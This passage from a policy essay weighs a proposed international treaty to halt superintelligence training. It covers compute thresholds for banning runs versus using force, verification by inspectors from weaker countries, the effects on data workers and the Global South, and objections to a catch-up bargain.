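Advocates of a halt can say that a superintelligence would be equally dangerous wherever it was built, and that being weak does not give a country the right to endanger everyone else. This argument justifies stopping a project that really could produce superintelligence, but not attacking every training run that slightly exceeds the limit.

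A treaty could set a much higher compute threshold for using force than for banning a training run. It might, for example, ban training above 10^24 FLOP but allow an attack only on a run heading for 10^26. At the speed MIRI assumes, a country with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26, which would leave plenty of time for sanctions and talks. Better algorithms would shorten the safe delay, so the council would have to be able to lower the threshold. Except in an emergency, independent judges could review the evidence before an attack. They could also award compensation for mistakes.

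Miailhe suggests that countries without frontier laboratories could pool their computing budgets and expertise, which would give them a stronger claim to take part in verification. If Kenyan and Brazilian inspectors had helped collect the evidence, an accusation against a weak country would be harder to dismiss as an American or Chinese pretext. But a great power could still ignore the judges, and no change to the treaty would make it fear a weak country as much as a strong one.

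### Workers and data

A halt would apply to future AI systems, but many complaints are about existing ones. The civil-society coalitions object to the treatment of people who prepare data for AI models, and to the industry's use of minerals, land, energy and water from the Global South. The South Centre wants countries to control how companies collect national data, and to share in the profits.

Free access to a chatbot would not raise the wages of someone who labels violent images for it. A halt might even put that person out of work, because companies would train fewer large models. A halt also would not stop most of the uses that the coalitions want to ban. Training a facial-recognition system takes only a tiny fraction of 10^24 FLOP, so a government could still train one legally and use it against protesters.

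Advocates can fairly reply that a treaty against superintelligence need not solve every problem with AI, that labour and privacy laws would deal with these harms better, and that fewer training runs would need fewer new data centres. But a country with little influence over large technology companies may find it hard to pass or enforce labour and privacy laws by itself.

The agency could help because it would buy, or at least arrange, access to models for many countries at once. It could refuse to deal with companies that underpaid data workers or used data without permission. Governments could also give part of the levy to the people whose work and data the companies had used. These measures would complicate the negotiations and might make companies resist the halt more strongly, but they would not make the training limit harder to enforce.

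### Objections to the bargain itself

Some countries might refuse any halt that let others keep something they themselves could not build. India objected to the nuclear treaty for this reason. A catch-up allowance would reduce the inequality in AI, but a country that insisted on complete equality would want the leaders to delete their best models or hand them over. The United States and China probably would not do either.

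The civil-society coalitions are wary of a fund for a different reason. They think the present AI industry lacks legitimacy and want to reduce its power. If the fund depended on a share of AI companies' revenue, every recipient would benefit when those companies made more money. Governments could pay from general taxation instead, but the halt would still protect today's leading companies from new competitors.

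Others might object to the exchange itself. If people have a right to benefit from AI, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, governments should not have to accept a training limit before their citizens receive those benefits. Rich countries could answer this objection by sharing AI unconditionally and asking separately for support for a halt. They would then have to persuade other governments that the danger was real, because those governments would receive the benefits even if they refused to join.
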